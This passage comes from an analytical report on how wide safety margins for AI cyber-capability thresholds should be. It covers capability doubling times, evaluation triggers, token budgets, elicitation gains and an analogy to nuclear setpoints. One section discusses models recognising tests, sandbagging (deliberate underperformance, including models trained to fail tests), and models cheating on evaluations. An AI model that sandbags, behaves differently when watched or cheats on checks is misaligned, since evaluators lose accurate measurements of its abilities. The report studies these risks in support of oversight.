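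If *d* is measured in doublings and *r* is 3, a model half a doubling beyond the alert threshold escapes notice about 22 per cent of the time, and a model one full doubling beyond it about 5 per cent of the time. An allowance of *U* = 1.5 covers only 0.58 doublings, so *r* would have to be about 5 for the tests to catch 95 per cent of models within that distance. Where there are no tests between the easy tasks and the complete attacks, *r* is zero, and a model can cross the whole gap unnoticed. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing new tests between the current frontier and more severe dangers, which keeps progress visible and limits how late a crossing is detected.

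### What the tests leave out

Even a perfectly measured solve rate is only a proxy for what attackers could do. Google describes its challenges as a proxy for uplift because it believes models make sophisticated attacks cheaper by automating all or part of certain key skills. METR warns in a draft that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm.

Active defenders are the most obvious omission from the test that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) relies on, a simulated corporate network in which an AI agent has to complete 32 steps. The paper calls this test the best public proxy for autonomous attacks but not a direct estimate of how often real ones succeed. If defenders had a 2 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, an agent that made no mistakes would finish only about 52 per cent of its attacks.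 At 5 per cent per step, it would finish about 19 per cent.

A test without defenders overstates ability, but making *U* smaller for that reason would be a mistake without evidence about detection. A criminal who can cheaply repeat an attack against hundreds of companies does not need to succeed half the time. Models may also improve faster at evading detection than at breaking in, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests neglected evasion.

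Testing a model without human help can instead underestimate the risk. If the model gets stuck at one of the 32 steps, a human attacker could do that step by hand and leave the other 31 to the model. Google's threshold concerns uplift to human attackers, so a test of the model working alone may miss much of that uplift.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model tries as hard in a test as it would for an attacker. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. Anthropic's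 scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87.

The transcripts included some from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled about 60 per cent of these as tests with one wording of the question, and at least 95 per cent with another. Capture-the-flag challenges are presumably easy to recognise as tests, since few real users ask for a hidden string.

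Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or change their behaviour because of it. Evidence on the other two questions is mixed. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), leading models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, although they may often have suspected it silently. The same paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress such remarks, and the model sometimes misbehaved more. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model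 seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Most of this evidence is about models' behavior rather than their hacking ability. For a capability test, the worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Researchers can induce it. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to do worse on tests under certain conditions, mixed them with decoys, and challenged a second team to find them. The paper also warns that bad actors could train models to defeat dangerous-capability tests. Models might also sandbag on their own in cyber tests, but none of these studies demonstrates it.

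Sandbagging is hard to account for in *U*. A developer can calculate bounds on the error from a small test, but a model that fails on purpose could be hiding any amount of ability, so a factor of 1.5 or 5 would be a guess. It is better to look for sandbagging directly, for example by training the model further on the tasks and checking whether its score rises sharply. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says one reason for thorough elicitation is that it helps to show that nobody has altered a model to fail its tests. But the paper also says that testers can always find another way to improve a score, so there is no obvious point at which to stop.

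### How nuclear engineers set a shutdown point

Nuclear engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. A reactor has safety limits on quantities such as pressure to protect the barriers that contain radioactive material. Instruments automatically shut the reactor down when a quantity reaches a setpoint on the safe side of its limit. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the setpoint to leave enough room for the automatic action to correct the abnormal condition before the reactor exceeds the limit.

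The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), an early draft of its current guidance, describes two distances below a reactor's safety limit. The first is between the safety limit and a lower analytical limit. Safety calculations show that the reactor will stay within the safety limit if the protective action starts before the reactor passes the analytical limit. This distance gives the plant time to respond, much as *L* gives a developer time to build safeguards. The second distance is between the analytical limit and the setpoint, which is low enough to allow for instrument errors, including drift, the slow change in an instrument's readings between calibrations.

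The final version, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses an industry standard for the size of these allowances. Each allowance for random error must cover 95 per cent of the errors, with 95 per cent confidence. An engineer who makes no assumptions about how the errors are distributed needs 59 measurements to use the largest observed error as the allowance. This is feasible for an instrument, but a developer that held two evaluation rounds a year would need almost 30 years to collect as many measurements of growth between rounds. Under the standard, engineers who have too little data should use a bounding estimate and document the reasons for it. AI developers could do this now by publishing the largest gain they consider possible between rounds and explaining why.

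When errors are random and independent, and so can partly cancel, engineers may combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total than adding them. Treating *E* and *U* this way, as numbers of doublings, would reduce their combined factor from 2.25 to about 1.77 and raise the 7.7-hour alert to 9.8 hours. But the NRC's *Evaluation of Instrument Setpoints During Modifications* warns that this method leaves too small a margin when the errors are known to run in one direction. Later elicitation only adds to what a model can do, so multiplying *E* and *U* in full is safer.

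Drift over several periods can be totalled by adding the allowance for each period or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The 2021 guide mentions an instrument with a drift allowance of 0.25 per cent for every six months, which stays in service for 24 months between calibrations. Adding the four allowances gives 1 per cent, while the square-root method gives 0.5 per cent. Engineers have argued about which method is right for instruments. AI capability has risen steadily, so a developer has to count every month's growth in full.

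At each calibration, technicians in this field compare the setpoint with the one they left last time, and investigate if it has moved more than expected. The 2014 draft recommends a tolerance just wide enough to cover 95 per cent of normal changes, because a wider one would hide faults. A developer could easily make a similar check after each evaluation round by comparing actual growth with the growth its margin assumed. In the worked example, a developer that assumed a doubling time of eight months expects its models to improve by a factor of 1.68 in six months. If they improve by a factor of 2.3, the true doubling time is probably nearer five months and the alert threshold is too high.

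The nuclear industry learned some of this from its own mistakes. According to ISA (2000), the professional society that wrote the standard, some plants had placed setpoints exactly at the permitted limit, with no apparent allowance for error. Others had placed them so near the end of an instrument's range that drift carried them outside it, and the shutdown could no longer trigger. Similarly, an alert could never trigger if its threshold were above the highest score that a saturated test can give.

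The comparison with steam pressure fails because AI cyber capability has no agreed unit, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Engineers everywhere measure steam pressure in units they can check against a common standard, and the pressure doesn't change because someone is watching the gauge. A time horizon depends on which tasks the testers choose and which people they time, so two laboratories could get different answers for the same model. Google states its CCL as expected harm at severe scale, not in hours.

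Anterola and colleagues propose expected annual harm as a common unit for cyber thresholds. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the damage expected without AI. Expected harm is closer to what matters than a time horizon is, but it is far harder to measure. Their starting figure for worldwide cybercrime is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their values for success rates and attack volumes as illustrative. The tenfold range in the starting figure alone is wider than the whole margin in the worked example, where the lowest of the three alerts in the table was about an eighth of the threshold.

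## How much cyber capability grows between evaluation rounds

The width of the safety margin needed depends mainly on how fast models improve, which several groups have measured for cyber tasks. Most recent estimates of the doubling time are between four and six months. But the estimates have changed a lot with new models and tasks, and some of the strongest models of 2026 were well ahead of the fitted trends.

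### Estimates of the doubling time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on what it calls narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises such as breaking into a web application or working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how its staff turn the results into a time horizon. They measure a task's length by how long it takes human experts, whom they timed on more than a third of the tasks, using experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task it would complete 80 per cent of the time using at most 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

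In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range understates the uncertainty, because every estimate uses the same tasks and expert completion times, and only six of the tasks take eight hours or more.

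The safety margin needs to be much wider under the February figure than under the November one. Cyber capabilities may have started growing faster, as AISI believes, but AISI fits its curve to only a few models and had even fewer in November, so some of the change could be noise.

Two independent studies found doubling times closer to the February figure. Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five offensive security benchmarks in June 2025 and found a doubling time of roughly five months. The best models had a time horizon of only six minutes at 50 per cent success, though the evaluations were single-shot, which Peters lists as a limitation. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a larger study by the research firm Lyptus, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. At 50 per cent success, the time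 horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. The safety margin therefore depends heavily on where the trend line starts, and a developer planning its next evaluation round should use the more recent trend.

METR's time horizons mainly measure performance on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each model six times on every task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 showed time horizons doubling about every 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

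METR has also revised its estimates. When it changed its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. These revisions made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. At METR's current pace, a 20 per cent error equals about six weeks of progress and a 55 per cent error almost three months. Errors of that size should be included in *U*, the allowance for errors in the test.

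| Source | Date of estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | June 2025 | Five offensive security benchmarks | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI | November 2025 | Narrow cyber tasks | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI | February 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks, at most 2.5 million tokens each | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | 2026 | 291 offensive security tasks | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024; 9.8 months since 2019 |
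| METR, reported by Metavert | As of October 2026 | Over 100 tasks, mainly software | 50% | 4.2 months since 2023 |

### Models that outgrew the tests

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Since the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, AISI could not tell where either model would have started to fail. METR reached a similar limit in May, when it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

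*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, some of them new and much harder, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals are wide, but neither includes zero.

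The doubling time also depends on how many tokens testers allow. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that for models from the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so tests with a small one underestimate them more. If the doubling time is 4.7 months with the small budget, it would be about 2.9 months with the large one. AISI doesn't give the 2.9-month figure, which is rough because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the 60 per cent comparison. It is still the more relevant figure for a safety margin if attackers can afford the larger budget.

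Cheating, by contrast, will make the measured trend steeper than the real one if testers miss some of it and newer models cheat more successfully. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on METR tasks longer than eight hours because the model had not solved them legitimately. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

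### Results on simulated networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks similar to Google's end-to-end challenges. *The Last Ones* simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. Completing it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two such ranges.

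No model finished The Last Ones until April 2026, when Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

Ten runs are too few to measure the size of such a gain. If two equally good models had ten runs each and nine successes in total, chance would split the successes at least as unevenly as 3 to 6 in more than a third of cases. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. AISI points out that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its view of frontier capabilities, so a developer that tests only new models could miss such gains.

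By December, models had also solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. With 11 successes in 11 runs, the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 76 per cent.

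AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies, but strong evidence of how abruptly a test can stop being useful. AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). A developer that used Zero Energy as its only early warning evaluation, and counted only completed attacks, would have seen GPT-5.6 Sol fail every attempt and its successor succeed every time.

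### How far coding skill carries over to hacking

To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, write a program that triggers the flaw, run it, study the error and try again. Fixing a bug involves much the same steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees cyber skill as a by-product of better programming and autonomy rather than of training in hacking, which is unsurprising given this overlap.

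Models' cyber and software skills have risen together. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI found that models had gone from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5 per cent to over 40 per cent. AISI also compared its cyber doubling time of 4.7 months with a software doubling time of 4.2 months, which it calculated from METR's data at the same 80 per cent success rate. METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, so the similarity between the two figures is slightly weaker evidence that the skills rise together.

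Time horizons for software and cyber tasks can grow at a similar pace but differ in length. Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, while Lyptus put the same model at about three hours on offensive security tasks, both at 50 per cent success. The gap is two doublings, though Lyptus's limit of two million tokens per task may explain part of it. A developer can reasonably use the software trend to guess how fast cyber ability is growing, but can't infer a model's cyber time horizon from its coding score.

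Coding scores are also hard to interpret, because one benchmark can suggest a small improvement where another suggests a substantial one. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, three months after Gemini 3 Pro. In Google's model card, the score rose from 76.2 to 80.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs from public software projects, and from 56.9 to 68.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model works through a command line. Google reached the same conclusion about cyber capability for both models.

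Skill on narrow cyber tasks carries over least well to long attacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, a cyber range that tests long attacks, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The difference was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Claude Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

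Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the frontier by an average of four months on general benchmarks. Judging GLM-5.2 by its general ability or its narrow cyber skills would therefore have overestimated how far it would get through a network. AISI treats the comparison on cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. If planning was the obstacle, the next improvement in agentic coding might remove it, and GLM-5.2's range results could then catch up quickly.

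Even within cyber, skills improve at different rates. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance at exploiting known flaws, but was less sure that it was a major advance at finding new ones. Recorded vulnerabilities rose sharply after the model's release, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which is heavily checked open-source software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on a meaningful minority of AISI's tasks.

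The security company Irregular tested two successive OpenAI releases and found uneven gains. According to its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol found, at a similar or slightly lower cost per success. The gains were much larger with the next model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on its simulated attacks rose from 27 to 59 per cent. On FrontierCyber, which asks models to find new flaws in real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on the medium ones, and from 17 to 39 on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

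GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so challenges that human experts consider harder aren't always harder for a model. This is a problem for any alert that relies on models passing easier tests first.

### What should prompt a new test

A developer can retest after a set increase in training compute, after a set period, when general benchmark scores rise, or at every release. Each method can miss a different kind of improvement.

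In 2024, Google planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute. Compute seemed a sensible measure of progress then because most of a model's ability came from pretraining, the main training run on a huge body of text. Pretraining improves models fairly predictably as compute increases. Since then, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method suits coding and hacking because a computer can automatically check whether a program ran or the model retrieved the flag in a hacking exercise.

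Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability while adding little to total compute. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 5 on reinforcement learning, then increases the 5 to 50. Reinforcement learning has grown tenfold, but the total has risen only from 105 to 150 units, or by a factor of 1.43. A trigger set at six times the original total would not go off until reinforcement learning reached 530 units, more than a hundred times its original amount.

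Adjusting for better methods doesn't solve this, because to count an improved algorithm as extra effective compute, a developer has to know how much ordinary training would have produced the same gain. For pretraining, it can estimate that amount from how well the model predicts text. But reinforcement learning on security exercises might greatly improve a model's hacking without changing its text prediction, so there is no single way to convert improvements into compute. Google's other condition, three months of fine-tuning, measured time, not the amount of training, and a company with more chips can do far more training in three months. Neither condition counted the computation a model uses while it works, although *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that using more of it kept improving results on the ranges, with no plateau.

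A fixed calendar interval avoids these problems, since a developer doesn't need to know where the improvement came from. It also fits the margin formula directly, because the doubling time is in months. But an interval that was short enough when the developer chose it becomes too long if progress speeds up. To limit growth between tests to half a doubling, a developer would have to test every 2.35 months if the doubling time is 4.7 months, and about every six weeks if it is 2.9 months.

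Testing after a jump on general benchmarks takes fewer resources, and AISI has used a version of this trigger, testing when a model beats the previous best on general capability benchmarks. The choice of benchmark can determine whether a test happens. For the two Gemini models, a rule that required a ten-point gain would have triggered a new test based on Terminal-Bench but not on SWE-bench Verified. General benchmarks may also miss the effect of specialised security training, but AISI's list of triggers includes fine-tuning for a specific domain, new tools, longer context windows, and outside developments such as new agent software.

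Testing every release, roughly what Google does for new frontier models, catches sudden leaps but leaves little time to build safeguards. Testing during training as well would help. Deciding what counts as a release is also hard. A rule limited to new models would have skipped the stronger version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May, because it was a later version of an existing model.

Thorough testing also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and publication can take much longer. METR added Gemini 3 Pro to its public list on 3 February 2026, more than two months after the model's release and in the same month that Google released its successor. Developers have access to their own models much earlier than METR does, but they also have to choose between testing thoroughly and testing often.

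Because these triggers have different weaknesses, a combination works better than any one of them. A maximum interval in months between evaluations limits how much steady progress can build up, and a short cyber test on each saved version would catch many of the sudden jumps. General benchmarks and compute are better used to justify testing early than to justify delaying a test.

### How much of a doubling passes between two rounds

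Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came three months after Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI has moved faster, with five successive models in the GPT-5 series added to METR's list between August 2025 and April 2026, about one every two months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, two months is about 43 per cent of a doubling. METR's template for smaller developers allows at most six months between full assessments.

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
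|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 0.38 doublings, or 1.3 times | 0.75 doublings, or 1.7 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 0.64 doublings, or 1.6 times | 1.28 doublings, or 2.4 times |
| 2.9 months (rough figure for a larger token budget) | 1.03 doublings, or 2.0 times | 2.07 doublings, or 4.2 times |

Time horizons go through about two-thirds of a doubling in three months, according to the February estimate. A developer that tests every three months therefore needs only a modest allowance for growth, unless it also has to allow time for building safeguards. Time horizons more than double if rounds are six months apart, and they quadruple on the fastest estimate.

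These are averages, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. If its predecessor was on the trend and the developer had last tested six months before, a model seven months ahead of the trend would bring 13 months of normal progress in a single round. At 4.7 months per doubling, that is 2.8 doublings, or a 6.8-fold increase in task length. The conversion is approximate because the seven-month estimate comes from Epoch AI's index, which doesn't measure task length. The estimate's confidence interval of 3 to 13 months gives a range of 3.8 to 16 times.

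The worked example, with a 40-hour capability threshold, a five-month doubling time and tests every six months, set the alert at 7.7 hours, leaving room for 2.3-fold growth. After a jump the size of Mythos Preview's, a model just below that alert would be at about 52 hours, above the threshold, even if the test had measured it perfectly. If the jump were at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the model would be at about 29 hours. It would stay below the threshold only by using up much of the margin the developer had set aside for test errors and for what users can add.

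## How much capability users can add after release

A model can become more capable after its release even if its developer never changes it. Users can build it a better scaffold, give it more tools, allow it more attempts, pay for longer runs, train it further, or have several copies work together. The factor *E* in the margin formula accounts for these gains. The worked example set *E* at 1.5, but users have sometimes added far more, usually because the testers had put little effort or money into the model.

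*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques that improve a model after its initial training, from web browsing to step-by-step prompting. It measures each technique by how much more training compute a model would have needed to do equally well without it. If a model trained with 10 units of compute and given a tool matches a model trained with 50 units and no tool, the tool is worth a factor of five. Most of the techniques were worth more than five, and some more than 20. Any extra training usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original training run, though some techniques made the model far more expensive to use. One agent program let GPT-3.5 beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 at programming, at about 80 times the running cost.

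In its first framework, published five months later, Google aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, a technique worth a factor of five would equal about 90 per cent of that interval, and one worth a factor of 20 would exceed it. The comparison is loose because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on may have reported the benchmarks on which their techniques did best. Their examples came mostly from mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and a technique that helps with arithmetic may not help with hacking. They also expected diminishing returns from combining techniques.

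### Better scaffolds and more attempts

Some early cyber tests missed most of what a model could do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5 per cent on one class of memory flaw and 24 per cent on a more advanced class. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, reached 100 and 76 per cent after making straightforward changes to the agent software. On InterCode-CTF, a set of challenges from a high-school competition, earlier work had reported success rates of up to 40 per cent. A team that included Petrov and Volkov worked on it for five weeks and reached 92 per cent.

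Petrov and Volkov then tried paying outsiders to do the elicitation. In March 2025 their organisation, Palisade Research, and the training company Hack The Box ran a 48-hour contest for human teams and AI agents. It had 20 challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade had chosen a difficulty level where it expected AI to solve about half the challenges, but four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four had taken about 500 hours to develop, and another only 17.

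Part of the surprise was that the challenges were easier for AI than Palisade had expected. Palisade had based its forecast on one of its own older agents, which solved 14 of the 20 challenges in the contest. The better agents therefore added about five challenges rather than nine, and some of that gain may have come from their models rather than their scaffolds.

Two agents that had each solved 19 challenges in the first contest entered a second one with 62 challenges. One solved 20 and the other solved five. Palisade had not designed the weaker agent to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. A developer whose scaffold lacked a similar tool could badly underestimate its own model's capability.

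Petrov and Volkov estimated from this second contest that AI agents had a 50% chance of solving challenges that took a median participant about an hour. Three months later, Peters's estimate was six minutes. Elicitation may explain part of this tenfold difference, because Peters's models had only one attempt at each task and the contest agents were not limited to one. It can't account for all of it, because the two studies also used different tasks and timed different people.

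Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured what an attacker could add with very little money. They allowed themselves eight hours on a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36, and no help from a stronger model or from published solutions. They started with a small open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and an existing scaffold, then tried five ways to improve the result:

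- more attempts at each challenge
- more steps within each attempt
- letting the model revise its own prompt after a failure
- training the model on its own successful attempts
- letting the model redesign the scaffold's workflow

The original agent solved 58 per cent of 36 InterCode challenges with one attempt at each. Revising the prompt worked best, raising the number solved by more than 40 per cent, from about 21 to at least 29, and did better than simply trying again. Google's practice of giving a model 10 to 200 attempts already captures much of what repetition adds, but repeated attempts alone don't show what a model can learn from one failure before it makes the next attempt.

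Training on just 33 successful attempts also improved the model's results on challenges it had not seen. Training for twice as long made its solutions less varied, which hurt its results when it was allowed many attempts.

Hacking suits this kind of improvement, as it suits reinforcement learning, because success is easy to check. But the gains depend heavily on whether the attacker can retry. Someone who studies a copy of a program on their own computer can reset it after every failure, while a live login page may lock the account or alert its owner. Wei and colleagues found that a small budget improved results much less when the attacker had only one chance. Capture-the-flag scores based on many attempts are therefore a better guide to attacks on software that can be copied than to attacks on a live network. The study also used a weak model and easy challenges by 2026 standards, so the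 40 per cent figure doesn't transfer to current models. Its more lasting finding is that $36 was enough to change the result of a test.

### Larger token budgets

Even with a good scaffold, a model can't solve a task if its token budget runs out first. AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Older models gained relatively little from the largest budgets. Models released in November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the tokens evaluators typically allowed, and about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

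Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That increase could take an unmodified model past a capability threshold.

In July, AISI reported that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon, at 80 per cent success, from about two hours to about 14. This sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, which would take 13 months at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. A developer that tested with the smaller budget would need to set *E* at about 7 to allow for users with the larger one. In the worked example with a five-month doubling time and tests every six months, this would lower the alert threshold from 7.7 hours to 1.7 hours.

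Testing with more tokens is much cheaper. AISI spent about $10 on an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens, so ten attempts at each of 50 challenges would cost about $5,000. With that limit, *E* would need to cover only what users could gain from more tokens, better scaffolds and further training. The newest models scored even higher with 100 million tokens or more, so some gain from extra tokens remains.

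Very long tasks are harder to test this way. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, although individual tasks vary widely. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week of work takes billions. AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, a billion-token run would cost about $850, and 500 such runs about $425,000. A large company could afford this before a major release but might hesitate to repeat it for every version. An attacker with one valuable target needs only one success. As tokens get cheaper, an attacker with a fixed budget can also buy more of them, which makes an unchanged model more useful to that attacker.

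A developer can't safely reuse the value of *E* it measured on its last model either, because newer models gain more from a large budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern in tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks.

Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, as it can in coding and hacking. On a medical benchmark, by contrast, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. On AISI's simulated networks, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and AISI noted that the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. Buying more tokens is therefore the easiest of all the routes for an ordinary criminal, since it takes only money.

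### Specialised training and teams of agents

Google has provided an example of what specialised training adds. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it announced in July 2026, is the small general model Gemini 3.5 Flash with further training in finding, confirming and fixing software flaws. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, report how many distinct, confirmed flaws three models found in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, when each had the same number of runs:

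| Model | Flaws found in V8 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, the base model | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 |

The specialised model found 55 flaws, 17 per cent more than the 47 its base model found, but the difference could be luck. If two equally good models found 102 flaws between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. This is a rough check, because both models searched the same code and found some of the same flaws. Other results are better evidence that the training helped. The specialised model found ten flaws that neither of the other models found, and Popa and Flynn report significant gains over the base model on two other tests, one of which used undisclosed flaws that no model could have seen in training.

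Counting flaws also doesn't measure how well a model can exploit them. Google's cloud security team used the specialised model to search the company's own systems. The model found serious flaws within two hours, then wrote a fully reliable exploit. Popa and Flynn don't say whether the base model could have done the same, so it's unclear how much of this ability came from the training.

The evidence on teams of agents is thinner. Google normally runs the specialised model inside CodeMender, a security agent that calls it several times and combines the findings into one report. On CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, CodeMender could make up to five calls per report and performed competitively with much larger models. That result combines the benefits of training and of multiple calls. Wei and colleagues studied single agents to keep these effects separate. None of these studies isolates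 what cooperation adds, so a developer that wants to include it in *E* has to test for it or guess.

Google limited the specialised model to governments and trusted partners. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can train it in this way, but ordinary users of a hosted model, which runs only on the developer's servers, can do so only if the developer lets them.

### How far developers can control a hosted model

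Developers can reasonably reply that they already test their models with strong elicitation, and that they can tighten a hosted model's safeguards if users later find a way to get more capability out of it. Davidson and colleagues partly accepted this argument in 2023, writing that developers who monitor how people use a model, and can restrict it, may need a smaller safety buffer.

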